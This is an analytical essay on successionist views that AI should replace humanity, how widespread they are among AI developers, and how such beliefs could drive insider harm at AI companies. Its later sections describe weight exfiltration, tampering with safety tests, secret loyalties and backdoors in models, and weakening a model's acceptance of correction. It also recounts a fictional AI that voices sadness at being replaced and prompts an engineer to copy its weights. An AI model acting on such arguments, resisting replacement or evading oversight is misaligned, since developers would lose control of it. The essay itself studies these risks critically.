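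According to WIRED's report on his earlier event in San Francisco, Faggella believes a worthy successor must be conscious and must have "autopoiesis", by which he means the ability to keep evolving and generating new kinds of experience. A machine lacking either trait would not qualify, however intelligent it was. He wants to see the growth of "potentia", a term he takes from the philosopher Spinoza for the whole range of powers by which living things persist and expand.

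Most successionists make consciousness a condition for replacement. They accept that if people stepped aside for a machine that felt nothing, there might be no one left to enjoy anything. Faggella subtitled *Martin Rees*, an interview with the British astronomer, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". A reader of *Why I am not a successionist* who had followed the reasoning of several successionists, including Verdon, found that they expected AIs to have feelings and would be unhappy with a future without feelings. But nobody knows how to tell whether an AI is conscious. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can describe joy and pain fluently whether or not it feels either.

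The condition that a successor be conscious may restrain believers less than it seems to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conscious successor's future would be worth a million times as much as humanity's, and that a particular AI has a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. The expected value of replacing humanity with that AI would then be a thousand human futures. Someone who decided by expected value alone would go ahead while being 99.9% sure that the AI was not conscious. But the same calculation also supports waiting, because a century spent learning how to detect consciousness would take up a tiny part of a future lasting billions of years and would greatly improve the odds that the successor was conscious.

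Even a conscious AI with richer experiences than ours might not have a stronger claim to exist. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers several possible grounds for human moral importance, including rationality and the capacity to flourish through friendship, work and play. A future being might have much more of any of these. But Schwitzgebel points out that such theories probably need an egalitarian form, which weakens the inference from having more of these qualities to having a higher standing. We already reject that inference among humans, because a cheerful genius has the same right to life as a gloomy person of average ability. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) go further in *Human Extinction and AI*. They hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and consider an artificial successor only in case some other disaster is about to cause our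 extinction.

It is also unclear what the successor is supposed to have more of. *Alignment and succession* finds that maximising any of the popular candidates gives an absurd result. Complexity, by one standard mathematical measure, is greatest in random noise. Entropy is greatest in a dispersed cloud of gas, and its opposite, negentropy, in a universe frozen at absolute zero. The essay accuses Faggella of avoiding the problem by inventing a word, "potentia". One of its readers defended him, saying that potentia is not a quantity to maximise and that he is asking what sort of process should shape the future, without presuming that AIs will take our place. On that reading, Faggella is less of a successionist than his critics suppose, although the phrase "worthy successor" suggests replacement.

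The same essay imagines a salesman who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. A reader objected that this was unfair and described a forest that really would be better, with climbable trees the size of redwoods, glowing mushrooms to light the paths and no mosquitoes. The reader still would not want it to replace every forest on Earth, "since there is value in variety", which is also a reason to keep humans.

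A similar argument for handover does not require humans to die out. According to an essay published by the research group Forethought, an AI that locked in roughly today's human values would probably miss almost all the value the future could hold, so it would be better to hand control to AIs that revise their values through careful philosophy. The essay is mainly about whether to do this, and much less about when.

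### "AIs are our children"

Sutton's question about an off button for children rests on the argument that AIs are our offspring because we made them, and that good parents do not control their offspring forever. By this reasoning, people who insist on controlling a powerful AI are treating it as a slave. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports Sutton's view that this would be unethical, and that it may be right to regard some AIs more as citizens than as tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving vehicles.

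Some people count AIs as part of the human family. At the New York symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be fine if no humans survived, because AIs have learned from human text and the human spirit would live on in them.

Sutton weakened the first premise when he told Patel that whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something alien is "our choice". If so, people who see them as alien are not neglecting a child. Patel also pointed out that kinship alone is little reason to hand over power. Nazis were human, and we would worry about giving power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis. He thought parents could teach a child honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning the child's career. Sutton asked whether any values are universal, but he did not reject Patel's idea.

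Parents control small children closely, and the state locks up grown children who attack people. Citizens live under laws, so someone would still have the authority to stop an AI that became a citizen. Calling an AI a slave assumes that it has experiences or wishes of its own, which brings the argument back to the unsolved question of consciousness.

A parent who lets go of a child also takes most of the risk personally, whereas an AI company that let go of a superintelligence would be taking the risk for about eight billion people, almost none of whom have agreed to it. Sutton is closer to his critics here than his reputation suggests. He told Patel that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", and called this very important. He also remarked that most people already have no say over who controls the atom bombs, which is true but is usually a complaint. A reader of *Why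 I am not a successionist* thought that most humans might come to endorse some kind of successionism after enough reflection. But expecting people to agree later doesn't justify acting without their consent now, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient who would probably come to accept the operation.

### What would each argument license?

Some people came to these views without being persuaded by an argument. *Alignment and succession* traces much of the views' appeal to a "quasi-religious" feeling, common among people with a gift for mathematics, that the world of abstractions is purer than the human one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a 2015 attempt to found an AI religion, Way of the Future, devoted to a "Godhead" made of hardware and software. It is hard to say what such a feeling would justify, but for each of the four arguments, one can ask what someone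 who believed every premise would have good reason to do at an AI company. This is a question about logic rather than a prediction, because many people never act on their arguments.

Someone who thinks replacement is inevitable has little reason to do anything about it. Stealing a model or sabotaging a test would at most change the date. Sutton advises people to work towards their own "local goals", and calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way. Carelessness is more likely than theft or sabotage, since a tester who believes that no test can alter the outcome may not bother to run a difficult one. Verdon's followers have an additional reason to want faster development, but they can pursue it lawfully by founding a company or lobbying against regulation.

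The prejudice argument holds that no one's interests should count for less because of what they are, and it justifies advocacy for AI systems. An employee who accepts the argument might press the company to study whether its models can suffer, or object to deleting one. The same principle applies to humans, so the argument does not justify harming them.

An employee who insists on a worthy successor has good reason to oppose a careless release, and for most purposes would be on the safety team's side. A powerful AI that felt nothing could permanently take the successor's place, which this employee would consider worse than a long delay. Faggella himself warned his San Francisco audience that the current race to build advanced AI is reckless. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts him among the successionists who explicitly oppose human torment and destruction.

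The case for patience could weaken if the employee decided that a particular model was worthy, a judgement they might base on little more than long conversations with a model skilled at conversation. It would also weaken if they thought the company was about to make the model permanently obedient, because by waiting they could lose the chance to prevent it.

The belief that restraining AIs is wrong in itself gives developers the clearest reason to weaken safeguards. A developer who holds it doesn't have to wait for a superintelligence, or for proof that AI successors would be better than us. If it is wrong to restrain even today's models, then the wrong is happening at work every day, and the developer may be helping to commit it. Even small acts, such as tampering with a training score, would then seem worthwhile. The developer could also cite as a precedent the people who broke the law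 to help enslaved Americans escape, whom almost everyone now admires for it.

Even here, the employee must also believe that current systems really are victims and that one person may act for everybody else without asking. Sutton's public position supports neither belief, since he speaks of powerful AIs, exempts some simpler ones, and wants change to be voluntary.

Neither of those beliefs is anti-humanist. Someone could be devoted to humanity, expect it to flourish long into the future, and still think the company's model is a prisoner they ought to free. A search for successionists would miss that person but flag a colleague who expects machines to inherit the galaxy eventually and has no quarrel with the safety team's work. The beliefs that bear on insider risk concern the company's current models and what an employee may do to them without permission. Opinions about the distant future,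 or about whether humans matter more than other minds, have little bearing on the risk unless they lead to one of those beliefs.

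## How common are such views among people who build AI?

Nobody knows how common these views are, because no published survey of AI researchers or AI company staff appears to include a question about whether it would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity. People who write about the subject cite large surveys on other questions or rely on what they have heard in conversation.

### What the big surveys asked

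In a survey discussed in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI researchers rated how good or bad the long-run future would be for humanity, assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Because the survey classes extinction as extremely bad, respondents who would welcome it if a worthy successor took over have no way to say so.

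AI Impacts, a research group, ran a larger survey in autumn 2023 of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. In its best-known question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Other respondents saw different wordings, and the share who put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the question.

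The median of 5% is the probability given by the middle respondent when all are ranked by their answers. It does not mean that 5% of researchers expect extinction, still less that 5% would accept it. Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one dreads that outcome and the other thinks the minds that came afterwards would justify it. A supporter of handover might not count a willing transfer of power as "disempowerment", so even the forecasts are difficult to compare.

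University College London has surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers about their hopes and concerns. But researchers' concerns are no better a guide to how many hold anti-humanist views than their probability estimates are. A researcher may be unworried about AI replacing people because they think it impossible or because they wouldn't mind.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) comes slightly closer to measuring such views, because it reports how far 111 AI experts agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but someone who hopes AI will be a worthy successor to humanity could agree too, since they would fear an unworthy one.

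The same survey found large differences among groups of AI experts. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. A figure for successionism among academics could therefore be badly wrong for a company's safety team, or for the engineers who run its computing clusters.

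Some researchers object to such surveys altogether. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" with no account of how it would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was important to know whether most researchers are concerned, and that at least one survey should ask. Van Erven's complaint would be even more serious for a question about whether replacement is acceptable, because people would surely answer differently if they pictured a massacre than if they pictured a birth rate that fell slowly over a thousand years.

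### What journalists have heard

The most direct evidence about company staff comes from Sigal Samuel, who attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. In Vox in May 2026, Samuel reported that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy. The organisers let Samuel in on condition that the article quote only the keynote speakers by name. Samuel concluded that successionism "is not a fringe view".

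The guest list only weakly supports that conclusion. One guest, the former member of Congress Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and joked that this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". The joke implies that Faggella thought his supporters were outnumbered everywhere else. Carson and Samuel both attended without sharing the view, and some of the company staff may have too. The three companies together employ thousands of people, and Samuel does not say how many of them came.

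The guests also wanted different things. Afterwards, a couple of dozen of them went for drinks on a hotel balcony. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI and then take it "off the leash", and expected only a select group of humans to survive. The AI company researcher who did not mind if no humans survived was there too. So at least one person who works at such a company has expressed this view, though informally. It is not known how many others share it.

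Samuel also points to prominent people who have been friendly to effective accelerationism. Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's company. Sam Altman once told Verdon online that "you cannot outaccelerate me", though this reads like banter. These examples show that the movement was fashionable, but many people must have liked its enthusiasm for technology without having any opinion on whether biological life should continue.

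Jasmine Sun, a writer who covers the AI scene in San Francisco, has more systematically asked researchers at frontier AI companies how hopeful or fearful they are about AI. She spoke with them off the record for an hour at a time, and some were friends while others were strangers. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, she said that most of them thought the prospect of cures and abundance was worth the technology's dangers. Many also believed that somebody would build it whatever they did, so they might as well be involved and secure a share of the money. According to Sun, it was not uncommon for them to put the chance of AI killing everybody at about 10%, an outcome they feared rather than wanted, though they were building the technology anyway.

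Sun also met people with views she calls "successionist-lite" and described as "more niche". She did not think such a view was the "majority belief or common belief within the AI labs". Qureshi's *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), a summary by her interviewer, likewise refers to "a few" who hope that machines will run things.

Sun gave two examples. A man at a conference told her that everyone there was worried about what would happen to humans, but that his own worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?" By "monkeys" he meant humans. Another man, whom she called very influential, told her on a walk that he was "more interested in what the AIs are going to do with each other" in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun did not identify either man or say where he worked. The first man's remark was about who should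 govern, so it is closer to support for handing control to AIs than to support for human extinction, although Sun understood him to think that AIs deserved the future more. The second man's remark is closer to indifference, but someone can be more interested in AIs than in humans without being willing to let humans die out.

Qureshi asked whether these views were just posturing and edgy humour. Sun accepted that some of it was exaggerated, but thought that people use jokes to say what they cannot say plainly. She gave the example of the "permanent underclass", a half-joking name for everyone who will own no stake in AI. She said most people who use the phrase do not literally believe in it, but she knew young people who had taken jobs at AI companies because they were afraid of ending up there. This is a good reason to treat jokes as evidence of belief, but a weaker reason to expect successionist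 jokes to change what people do, because fear of being poor is a much more immediate motive than an opinion about the world a thousand years from now.

Sun's judgement deserves more weight than Samuel's as a guide to what is normal inside the companies, because she asked researchers about their opinions in general, while Samuel was at an event for people interested in this particular view. But Sun spoke only to people willing to talk to a writer. A researcher who looked forward to the end of humanity might have kept quiet about it even off the record, particularly after an xAI engineer had lost his job.

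Jaron Lanier, who has long criticised Silicon Valley from within, also said that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", but that they are in "stations of great influence". He gave no figure and named nobody in these remarks, which he made to the *Wall Street Journal* and which Landymore reproduces.

If Lanier is right about their influence, one chief executive with the view could matter more than 50 engineers, so a percentage may be the wrong measure. Sun makes a similar argument about beliefs of all kinds. She told 80,000 Hours that so few people can build frontier AI that their personal quirks can decide what gets built and who can buy it. Her example was DeepMind, which was running out of money in its early days when the investor Luke Nosek backed it because he believed in the idea, while other venture capitalists thought he was crazy.

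### Where the figure of 5 to 10% comes from

People sometimes claim, usually without giving a source, that 5 to 10% of AI developers would find it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. No survey seems to have produced that number. The closest thing to a source is a personal estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, although others may have used the figure before he published it.

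In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch wrote that he had met a surprising number of people who seemed to "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He thought more than 1% of AI developers felt this way, and "maybe as high as 10%", based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues. Many of them had told him that humanity probably did not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

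Critch's estimate is first-hand evidence from someone who knows the field well, but it is very rough. Among 300 colleagues, 1 to 10% would be 3 to 30 people. Critch has worked on the dangers of AI since 2012, so the people who discussed extinction with him were probably not typical developers. Shocking answers are also easier to remember, which may have raised his estimate.

His count also included people who don't believe AI would be a better successor to humanity. He lists selfishness and short-sightedness among the attitudes that can lead someone to accept extinction, and compares the selfish to tobacco companies that get rich by making people sick. A developer who foresaw disaster and carried on for the money would count, even with no opinion about whether machines should replace humans. That person might be just as great a security risk, but a search for anti-humanist opinions would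 not find them.

Critch gives almost the same range for people in general. He expects 1 to 10% of humans to go along with an economy that gradually stops serving people, until they too are dead and replaced by AI. Both figures are rough and they describe different things, but they are consistent with AI developers being no more inclined to accept extinction than anyone else.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, attributes a different pair of estimates to Critch: about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and about 10% would accept it because AI will be morally superior. The total would be 15% if the groups do not overlap, which is more than the highest figure he gave in 2024, and 10% if the larger group includes all of the smaller one. The commentary does not say whether they overlap. It stresses that one figure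 is double the other, but both are Critch's impressions, which are weak evidence for that comparison.

The commentary's main concern is utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing. If AIs could be much happier than people and far more numerous, a strict utilitarian might have to prefer a universe full of them. According to AI Frontiers, "a large fraction" of the people involved in AI development are utilitarians or close to it. It cites no survey, and its evidence is mostly that senior people have connections, including marriages and a shared house, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible.

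Even if the claim about utilitarians were true, it would not show how many people accept replacement. The AI Frontiers commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. It describes a compromise, from a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which very happy AIs would get 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. People who favour this arrangement, which the commentary calls a terrarium, want humans to survive, and on a cosmic scale 0.01% would be far more than humanity has now.

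*Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar claim about the AI safety and alignment community, saying that "a large fraction" of it endorses replacing humanity with a sufficiently advanced and aligned AI. Scott Alexander, who also knows that community well, says that almost everyone in it opposes successionism. The two writers may mean different things by replacement. If not, one of them is badly wrong about people they both know, which is a reason to be wary of anyone's impression of what AI researchers believe, including Critch's and Sun's. The claims that Axios and Dean Ball made in November 2026 don't help establish how common these views are either, because they were about handover.

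### What small numbers can hide

Even if 60 randomly chosen employees of a frontier AI company answered honestly and none thought replacement would be acceptable, a few percent of the staff could still hold that view. If 5% of the staff held it, the chance that a sample of 60 would miss all of them would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. Statisticians usually rule out a possibility if it would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the result, so this survey would rule out a share of about 5% or more, but not a much smaller one.

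If none of 60 people interviewed hold such views, dividing 3 by 60 gives an approximate upper limit of 5% on the share who do. In a company of 4,000 people, that could still mean 200 employees. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 interviews with nobody holding such views. Lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000, more people than answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

A survey that finds a few believers can also mislead, because some people misread the question, tick boxes at random or give a silly answer for fun. When the firm Public Policy Polling asked American voters in 2013 whether lizard people controlled society, 4% said yes. Suppose about 4% of an AI company's staff would answer any odd question this carelessly. If 40 out of 1,000 employees then said human extinction would be acceptable, it's possible that none of them would be sincere successionists. If 50 said so, 10 might be sincere,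 or none might be and careless answers might be slightly more common than usual.

It matters little whether 50% or 54% of staff hold a common opinion, but an error of this size can account for the entire result when an opinion is rare. Most of Critch's range of 1 to 10% is low enough that careless answers could make up a large part of what a survey found.

### What a sound survey would need

A sound survey would sample at random from a list of everyone in the group being studied, such as all technical staff at the frontier AI companies. Surveys of volunteers can give very different results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, the median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts had surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*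 attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, though the wording and answer format also differed, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys.

Even a survey that invites people at random can give a biased estimate if most of them don't reply, and response rates in surveys of AI researchers are often below 20%. If successionists were half as likely to reply as their colleagues, a true share of 4% would show up as about 2% of responses.

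The sample would also have to be large. If 12 out of 600 employees accepted AI replacing humanity, the best estimate would be 2%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.5%. Recording people's roles would show whether the view was more common among those who can copy model weights or change a training run, but in a team of eight it might also reveal who gave which answer.

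Staff would need to be confident that their employer could never see their answers. In one established method, each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. No one can then tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin or from the person's views. But about half of respondents will say "yes" because of the coin, so the researcher can subtract 50 percentage points from the share who said "yes" and double what is left. If 4% held the view, about 52% would say "yes".

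The coin tosses add so much random variation that with 600 respondents the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, twice the share being measured. Cutting it to 2 points would take nearly 10,000 people, more than twice as many as University College London reached. A survey of company staff would probably have to rely on ordinary anonymity instead, and have an outside body they trust collect the answers.

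The wording would need to separate forecasts from preferences, and preferences from any willingness to act on them. It might include questions like these:

- Do you expect AI to replace humanity, whether or not you would like it to?
- Would it be acceptable if humanity died out peacefully and conscious AIs carried on?
- Would it still be acceptable if most people alive had not agreed to it?
- Could it ever be right for an employee to help bring this about without the company's permission?

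The last question matters most for insider risk, and staff would be most reluctant to answer it truthfully. The survey could ask each question twice, with the wording reversed the second time, to catch careless respondents. Someone who agreed both that human extinction would be acceptable and that it could never be acceptable probably did not read the questions carefully.

Surveys should put the same questions to engineers in other industries and to the general public. Without that comparison, a company that found the view among 3% of its researchers could not tell whether it had attracted unusual people or whether the view was just as common elsewhere.

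## In what ways could such a view cause harm inside an AI company?

An insider acting on an anti-humanist view might take or release a model's weights, tamper with safety work, give a model hidden aims, or do a safety job badly. People already do some of these things for money, out of grievance, or for a foreign government, so an anti-humanist motive matters only if it adds to the risk from those motives.

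### Taking or releasing the weights

An insider can copy a model's weights only if their job lets them read the files or they find a way around the controls. In a 2024 report on securing weights, the US research institute RAND warned that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the potential value of weights in the billions of dollars and lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as reasons an insider might take them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of anyone stealing weights up to December 2025.

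Someone who wanted AI to escape human control could release a model's weights to everyone. By contrast, a thief who wants money has a reason to keep the weights scarce, because nobody pays much for a model that anyone can download, and a spy wants them for one government. Someone who released the weights to free AI from human control would have no buyer, foreign contact or unexplained income for an investigator to find.

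However, most of the arguments for replacing humans with AI give no reason to leak a model's weights, and an accelerationist can work for a company that publishes its weights legally.

Attachment to a particular model might be a stronger motive than any philosophy. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a fictional case in which Marcus, a co-founder and lead security engineer at an AI company, falls in love with an AI. His colleagues think of him as a "security hawk". The AI says it is sad that a newer version will probably replace it, and Marcus secretly copies its weights to his own server. He wants to save someone he loves, which does not require any opinion about the future of humanity. Months later, the company finds that the model is badly misaligned and retires it.

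Many more employees could leak research methods than could copy weights. According to a later RAND report, this knowledge exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and can leak when someone happens to see a screen. A leak might speed up AI development a little by helping a rival catch up, which an accelerationist would like. But the rival would also pay for it, so money is at least as plausible a motive as ideology.

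### Tampering with safety work

People who run safety tests or write up the results have the access to distort those results. Some also have a financial reason to, since employees with shares may gain if a model passes its tests and goes on sale on time. An aggrieved tester might spoil a result to embarrass a manager, and a spy might want a rival country to rely on a faulty model.

An employee who believed it was wrong to restrain AI would favour the model every time, and would have no reason to stop after one release. But a manager who saw only two or three generous test results could not tell this employee from an ambitious one who wanted the launch to succeed.

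*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a malicious insider can do more harm as companies use more powerful AI models internally, and that insiders may want to steal or sabotage the models themselves.

### Giving a model a secret loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if someone has trained it to serve their interests without its users knowing. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish this from a simpler backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would look for opportunities to serve those interests without needing a trigger, and would hide what it was doing. They judged that the models of the time could not yet do this but that models might soon be able to.

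Outsiders can plant misleading text on public websites and hope it ends up in a model's training data, but can't control whether the company filters it out. The later stages of training mostly use private data. Tampering with that data generally takes an insider, who can also see how the filters work. Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely.

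Money is a weaker motive for tampering with a model than for theft. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because tampering is difficult and pays poorly compared with stealing a model's weights or holding a company's data to ransom. They list ideology, foreign recruitment and personal grievance as insiders' motives. Anti-humanist beliefs could therefore matter more for tampering than for theft.

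Unlike a spy, who wants the model to serve a government, a successionist would presumably want it to serve no human at all and to pursue something like the spread of consciousness. This would be technically difficult because nobody can reliably give a model exactly the aims they intend, which is why companies employ alignment researchers. One person working in secret would probably do worse than those researchers, and might produce a successor that cared about something worthless. Weakening the training that makes a model accept correction would be easier, and would appeal more to someone who thinks all restraint is wrong.

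### Doing the job half-heartedly

An employee can cause harm without any special access by doing their own job badly. A reviewer can approve a test without reading it, or notice something odd in a model's behaviour and not follow it up. Suppose two reviewers check each safety test, and each independently misses one flaw in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. If one of them starts approving everything without checking, the pair miss one in ten, but the records still show that both reviewers signed off on each test.

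Carelessness is probably the most likely way for an anti-humanist view to do harm, because it takes no planning or courage and carries little risk of punishment. But the view is only one of many causes of carelessness, and tiredness, boredom and deadlines affect far more people.

### When the person in charge holds the view

All of these acts depend on colleagues not finding out, but a founder or chief executive who doesn't mind humans being replaced can often act openly. They can lawfully decide how many people work on safety, how long testing lasts and when to release a model. They can also put the company's weights on the internet as a product launch, which would probably be a crime if an engineer did it without permission.

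Insider-risk rules do not cover such decisions. They guard against people who pursue what Pistillo and colleagues call "a goal the organization did not intend", and a chief executive has a large say in what the organisation intends.

Leaders can also do harm covertly. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a chief executive might give a very powerful model a secret loyalty to him or her. Senior people can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might catch them. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Theranos and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. But a leader who did this would want power, and an anti-humanist view adds little to that motive, since someone determined to rule the future personally cares whether humans rule it.

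A leader's lawful decisions may matter more than sabotage by a junior engineer. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior staff have hands-on access to training and attract less attention than executives. But an engineer can affect only the systems they can reach, and only until a colleague notices, while a leader's priorities affect every model the company trains, perhaps for a decade. Hundreds of people carry out those priorities in good faith, and nobody raises an alarm because nobody has broken a rule.

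The main counter-argument is that leaders have much less freedom to act on their beliefs than this suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have reputational, legal and commercial reasons to release models safely. A chief executive who ignored them could lose customers, face lawsuits and be dismissed by the board. Competition also limits leaders who care deeply about humanity, since a company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its market to a faster competitor. If leaders with opposing views make much the same decisions, their opinions about the far future hardly matter.

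This is convincing for ordinary product decisions, since no investor wants a model that insults customers or leaks their data. It is less convincing for a danger that might take years to appear, because investors can profit in the meantime. Investors also can't easily dismiss some leaders. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the shareholder votes in its parent company through a special class of shares.

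Competition also makes it harder for a leader to go slower, while giving one who wants to go faster and spend less on oversight a good excuse. A leader's beliefs would matter most when the company was free to choose whether to wait. There is no public evidence that Page's or Elon Musk's opinions about replacement changed how their companies handled safety, so this harm remains hypothetical.

### Known insider cases at AI companies

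The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips and software Google uses to train large models. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

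A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft would do so. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge, but upheld the theft counts. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. He had applied to a Chinese government talent scheme, writing that he wanted to help China catch up in computing power, but the evidence points mainly to business ambition.

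Two more cases involve people changing jobs. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its chatbot, Grok, before leaving for OpenAI. *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports OpenAI's allegation that a former employee sent more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitched the device to Apple. If the allegations are true, both men seem to have been motivated by career or money.

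The most serious recent allegation suggests espionage. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) says that OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) notes that the criminal complaint does not say why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data.

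Prosecutors later alleged that the former OpenAI engineer accused of planting the bug had been in contact with the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets home for his wife and baby son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They also said he planned to fly to Saudi Arabia himself, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyer said he "came to the US with a dream", as Combs (2026) reports in *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*. No court has yet decided whether he planted the bug or what his motive was.

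In other cases, insiders changed an AI system instead of taking information. In February 2025 an xAI employee altered Grok's prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) to make it ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes an xAI co-founder as saying that the employee made a change they "thought would help" without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change after users pointed it out. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt, but did not name the person responsible or give a motive.

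The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, mentions an intern who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed him in 2024. Chinese press reports attribute the sabotage to resentment over how his team shared its resources, which would make it a case of grievance.

There is no public evidence that the insider in any of these seven cases wanted AI to replace humans. The xAI engineer lost his job in 2025 over what he had written, and no one has publicly accused him of misusing his access.

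Seven cases are too few to show that the motive is rare. If one insider in ten had it, a random sample of seven would include none almost half the time. These cases also aren't a random sample, because some acts are easier to detect than others. Stolen files often turn up at a new employer or in a pitch to investors, and users could see that Grok was behaving strangely. A safety test that someone deliberately ran badly would leave much less evidence.

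## Do extreme beliefs predict that an insider will do harm?

Security researchers in other fields have studied hundreds of spies, leakers, thieves and saboteurs, and found that ideology is a common motive, though money is more common. But to judge whether a belief predicts harm, an employer would also need to know how many people held it and never did harm, and studies of known offenders don't include those people.

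### Motives in known cases

In 2013, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), a British government body that advised organisations on security, published its *Insider Data Collection Study* of more than 120 cases from public and private organisations. The main motive was financial gain in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14%, and revenge in 6%. Only 6% of the insiders had joined their organisation intending to abuse their access.

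Ideology accounts for one case in five. Nearly half of all the insiders disclosed sensitive information, and only 5%, or about six people, committed physical or electronic sabotage. That is too few to show what usually motivates a saboteur.

American research on spies covers a longer period. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), part of the US Department of Defense, has published four reports on espionage by Americans since 1992. The latest, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (2017), uses published sources on 209 people who committed espionage or related offences. Where someone had several motives, Herbig judged which was strongest, but warned that such judgements are "subjective and inexact".

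| Began spying | Money | Divided loyalties | Disgruntlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 44% | 22% | 17% |
| 1980–1989 | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| 1990–2015 | 37% | 35% | 15% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause before the United States. The category includes Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied for Cuba for three decades without pay because they believed in its revolution. It also includes people who help the country where their parents were born and have no interest in political theory. The share who spied for an ideology was therefore probably lower than 35%.

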